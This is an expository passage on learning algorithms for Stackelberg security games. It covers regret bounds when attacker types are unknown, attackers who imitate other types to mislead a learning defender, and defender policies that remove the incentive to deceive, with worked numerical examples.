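When a new attacker type may arrive each time, the defender can't expect to learn the next attacker's payoffs exactly. Researchers usually judge a learning method by its regret, which is the total payoff the defender loses relative to the best fixed plan over the same attacks. (Minimax regret, described earlier, instead compares plans across possible payoffs in a single game.) Over T attacks,

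Regret = T × (expected payoff of the best fixed plan) − (total expected payoff of the plans used)

If V is drawn afresh for each attack in the guard example, a defender who always uses c = 0.6 adds 0.39 to the regret every time. With a good learning method, regret grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per attack shrinks towards zero. If regret is √T, the average is 0.1 after 100 attacks and 0.01 after 10,000.

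Personnat and colleagues study a leader (here, the defender) who knows each attacker type's payoffs but not how common the types are. Suppose there is one attacker per round, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the defender has ten possible assignments and faces four types. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their bounds on regret after 10,000 attacks are about 200 if the defender learns each attacker's type afterwards, and about 400 if the defender sees only the target. They prove that no method can do much better than the first bound.

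Chen and colleagues allow the number of attackers, their types and the number of targets each one hits to change arbitrarily from round to round. Their method's regret grows as √T, even when the defender sees only the combined outcome of all the attacks. The method expresses the payoff of every candidate plan in terms of a few basic plans, so one outcome provides an estimate for all of them. A 2015 method for a single attacker per round had regret that grew as T^(2/3). At 10,000 attacks, that is 464 rather than 100, again ignoring constants.

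Low regret does not guarantee a low loss, because the best fixed plan may be poor. If V alternates between 3 and 10, the best fixed plan loses 2.86 per attack on average. A defender who noticed the pattern and adjusted coverage each time would lose 2.29.

Both papers also assume that the defender knows what each type wants. Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, call this assumption unreasonable in practice and drop it. They prove that when the leader sees only the follower's action, every learning method has regret of at least the order of 2^(2L) in some games, where L is the number of bits needed to write down a payoff. With 32-bit payoffs, that is about 2⁶⁴. In these games the leader earns nothing unless its plan falls in one tiny region, and the follower's responses elsewhere give no information about where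 that region is.

This lower bound applies to the worst-case games. Letchford and colleagues had ignored very small regions partly because solutions there are arguably too unstable to be useful, so the bound may matter less when good plans occupy a larger part of the space.

If the leader also learns the follower's type after each round, Bollini and colleagues achieve regret that grows roughly as √T for a fixed number of leader actions. Their algorithm maps the regions for the common types, discards plans that must be clearly worse than the best, then repeats with a finer tolerance to include rarer types. To use it, a defender would need to attribute every attack reliably, which can be hard, as the disputed boundaries of APT41 suggest.

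### Attackers who imitate another type

All these methods assume that attackers respond honestly, meaning that each attacks its best target under the current plan. An attacker who knows that the defender is learning may do better by imitating an attacker with different payoffs. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, give an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 from a successful attack on either target. The attacker gains 3 from a success at A and 1 from a success at B, and a foiled attack is worth 0 to both sides.

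| Attacker's behaviour | Coverage the defender learns | Attacker expects | Defender expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | A 75%, B 25% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Acts as if both targets were worth 1 | A 50%, B 50% | 1.50 | −0.50 |

In both cases the attacker hits A. The imitated attacker would be indifferent between the targets, so this attack does not reveal the deception.

The attacker in this example pretends that the game is zero-sum, and the defender ends up with the maximin plan, which has the best guaranteed payoff whatever target the attacker chooses. Gan and colleagues prove that leading the defender to a maximin plan is always an optimal deception in their model:

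1. The defender can always guarantee the maximin payoff, so any plan it learns must give at least that payoff at the target it expects the attacker to hit.
2. That target must therefore have at least the minimum coverage needed for the maximin payoff.
3. A maximin plan can give every target exactly this minimum, and the attacker can choose whichever target it likes best. No other deception can leave that target with less coverage.

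The defender could have computed the maximin plan without observing any attacks. In the guard example, every attacker does at least as well by acting as if V were 10, so the defender learns to set c = 5/7. The expected loss is then 2.86, slightly more than the 2.81 from using the prior and ignoring the attacks.

To counter this, the defender can commit to a policy that specifies a plan for each type it might learn. In the example with targets A and B, the defender could commit to covering B one percentage point less than would be optimal against the type it learned. An attacker who pretends to value both targets equally would then have to attack B to keep up the pretense, for an expected payoff of 0.51. Behaving honestly would give it about 0.75, so it would no longer gain from this deception.

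Gan and colleagues look for the policy under which the defender loses least to deception. For each attacker type, they divide the defender's payoff under the policy by the defender's payoff against an honest attacker of that type, then maximise the lowest of these ratios. Their algorithm finds the best policy in polynomial time, and under that policy every type does best by being honest. The algorithm requires a finite list of possible types that both sides know, and an attacker who knows the policy. The attacker must also keep imitating the same type after the learning phase, and the model does not count either side's gains or losses during that phase. For infinite or unknown sets of types, they suggest randomising which of the tied targets the policy steers the attacker towards.

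In their simulations with randomly generated attacker types, ignoring deception reduced the defender's payoff very little. The loss became large when they always included a zero-sum type for the others to imitate. A defender should therefore worry most about deception when the attacker may plausibly want only to do as much damage as possible, as is often the case in security.

### When imitation does not pay

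An imitator has to attack targets it would not otherwise choose, and it can lose more by doing so than it gains from the deception. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a ranger who can patrol one of two areas and a poacher who is equally likely to be either of two types. Type A gains 3 from a successful raid on area 1 and 1/3 from one on area 2. Type B gains 1 from a successful raid on either area, and both types lose 1 if caught. The ranger gains 1 for catching a poacher in area 1 and 0.99 for catching one in area 2, and loses 1 for missing one.

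Against a known type A, the ranger would patrol area 1 with probability 3/4. Type B has no reason to imitate type A, because it would have to raid area 1 and its expected payoff would be −0.5, compared with 0 from being honest. Type A gains by imitating type B, because the ranger would then split the patrols evenly and a raid on area 1 would be worth 1.

The ranger can remove that gain with little loss. If the poacher seems to be type B, the ranger keeps the patrols almost evenly split but shifts them just enough to make type B prefer area 2. This lowers the ranger's payoff against a real type B by 0.005. A type A poacher would now have to raid area 2 to pass as type B, and would expect a payoff of −1/3. The policy gives the ranger an expected payoff of 0.2475, compared with 0 from the best single plan against both types.

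Deception is also not worthwhile for an attacker who cares too little about the future. Haghtalab and colleagues assume that each round is worth γ times as much to the attacker as the one before, perhaps because the attacker may not be around for later rounds. If payoffs are between 0 and 1 and the defender waits D rounds before acting on what an attack reveals, the attacker will never sacrifice more than γ^D/(1 − γ) in a round to mislead the defender. With γ = 0.9, a delay of about 50 rounds limits the sacrifice to 0.05. With γ = 0.99, the same limit requires about 760 rounds. Their search method tolerates small deviations from the attacker's best response, so it still works with these delays, but learning is very slow against a patient attacker.

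A deceiver may also control only part of the evidence. Butler, Nguyen and Sinha, in *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games*, study a defender who knows the attackers' payoffs and estimates a single value of λ from the choices of many attackers, one of whom is trying to distort the estimate. They prove that this attacker can move the estimate only within a certain interval. The defender can therefore infer a range for the true λ from the distorted estimate and plan for the worst value in that range. In their simulations, this substantially raised the defender's payoff and reduced the deceiver's. The same approach might help with unknown payoffs, but they did not test that.

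### Learning from a patient attacker

Albert and colleagues ask whether learning can help when the attacker is as patient as the defender and knows exactly how the defender will respond to each attack. A well-known result about pricing suggests it cannot. A seller who repeatedly offers an item to the same patient buyer, without knowing what the item is worth to the buyer, can't do better than charge the best single price every time, because a buyer who expects high prices to follow a purchase will hold back from buying.

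They find that this result does not carry over to Stackelberg games in general. In one of their examples, a guard protects one of two targets, and the defender gets 1 for foiling an attack and 0 otherwise. The attacker gets 1 for a successful attack on its preferred target and 0.5 for a successful attack on the other, but the defender does not know which it prefers. The best single plan foils half of all attacks.

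With two rounds, the defender can begin by splitting the guard evenly between the targets, then shift it towards the one attacked first. In the first round, the attacker earns 0.5 by honestly attacking the target it prefers and 0.25 by attacking the other to mislead the defender. The table shows the results for two sizes of shift.

| Second-round coverage of the first target attacked | Attacker's total if honest | Attacker's total if deceptive | Share of attacks foiled |
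|---|---|---|---|
| 66.7% | 0.833 | 0.917 | 41.7% |
| 62.5% | 0.875 | 0.875 | 56.3% |

The first row shows the best plan against an attacker whose preference is known, but using it here encourages deception and leaves the defender worse off than not learning. An attacker who valued the second round at less than 75% of the first would still be honest. The plan in the second row stops just short of making deception worthwhile, and its result matches the optimum Albert and colleagues report for two rounds. With five rounds, the optimum rises to 58.8%. A defender who knew the attacker's preference from the start could foil 66.7% of attacks with a fixed plan.

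They also give a general condition under which learning helps if the game lasts long enough. Under the best fixed plan, some group of types must have best responses that no other type shares, and the best plan against that group alone must differ from the fixed plan. The defender can then wait until the last round to use what it has learned, so a type that imitates another would have to choose actions that are worse for itself in every earlier round. In random games where the leader and follower each had five actions, the condition held in 40 of 100 games with two types and 71 of 100 games with five types.

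These frequencies may not apply to security games, because the defender's best plan often leaves an attacker type indifferent between targets. In Yin and Tambe's two-target game, the best plan leaves type 1 indifferent, so the condition fails. Learning might still help in that game, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. When the condition holds, it guarantees only some improvement, which could be very small if the defender uses the information in just one round.

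The results also depend on whether the defender can commit to a policy for the whole series of attacks. If the defender can't promise to limit its use of what it learns, the attacker has more reason to hide its preferences from the start. Albert and colleagues also assume that the defender has a prior and wants the best average result. They contrast this with a 2021 result by Balseiro, Kim and Russo, who showed that, under certain assumptions, a decision-maker who wants the best worst-case guarantee gains nothing from adapting over time.
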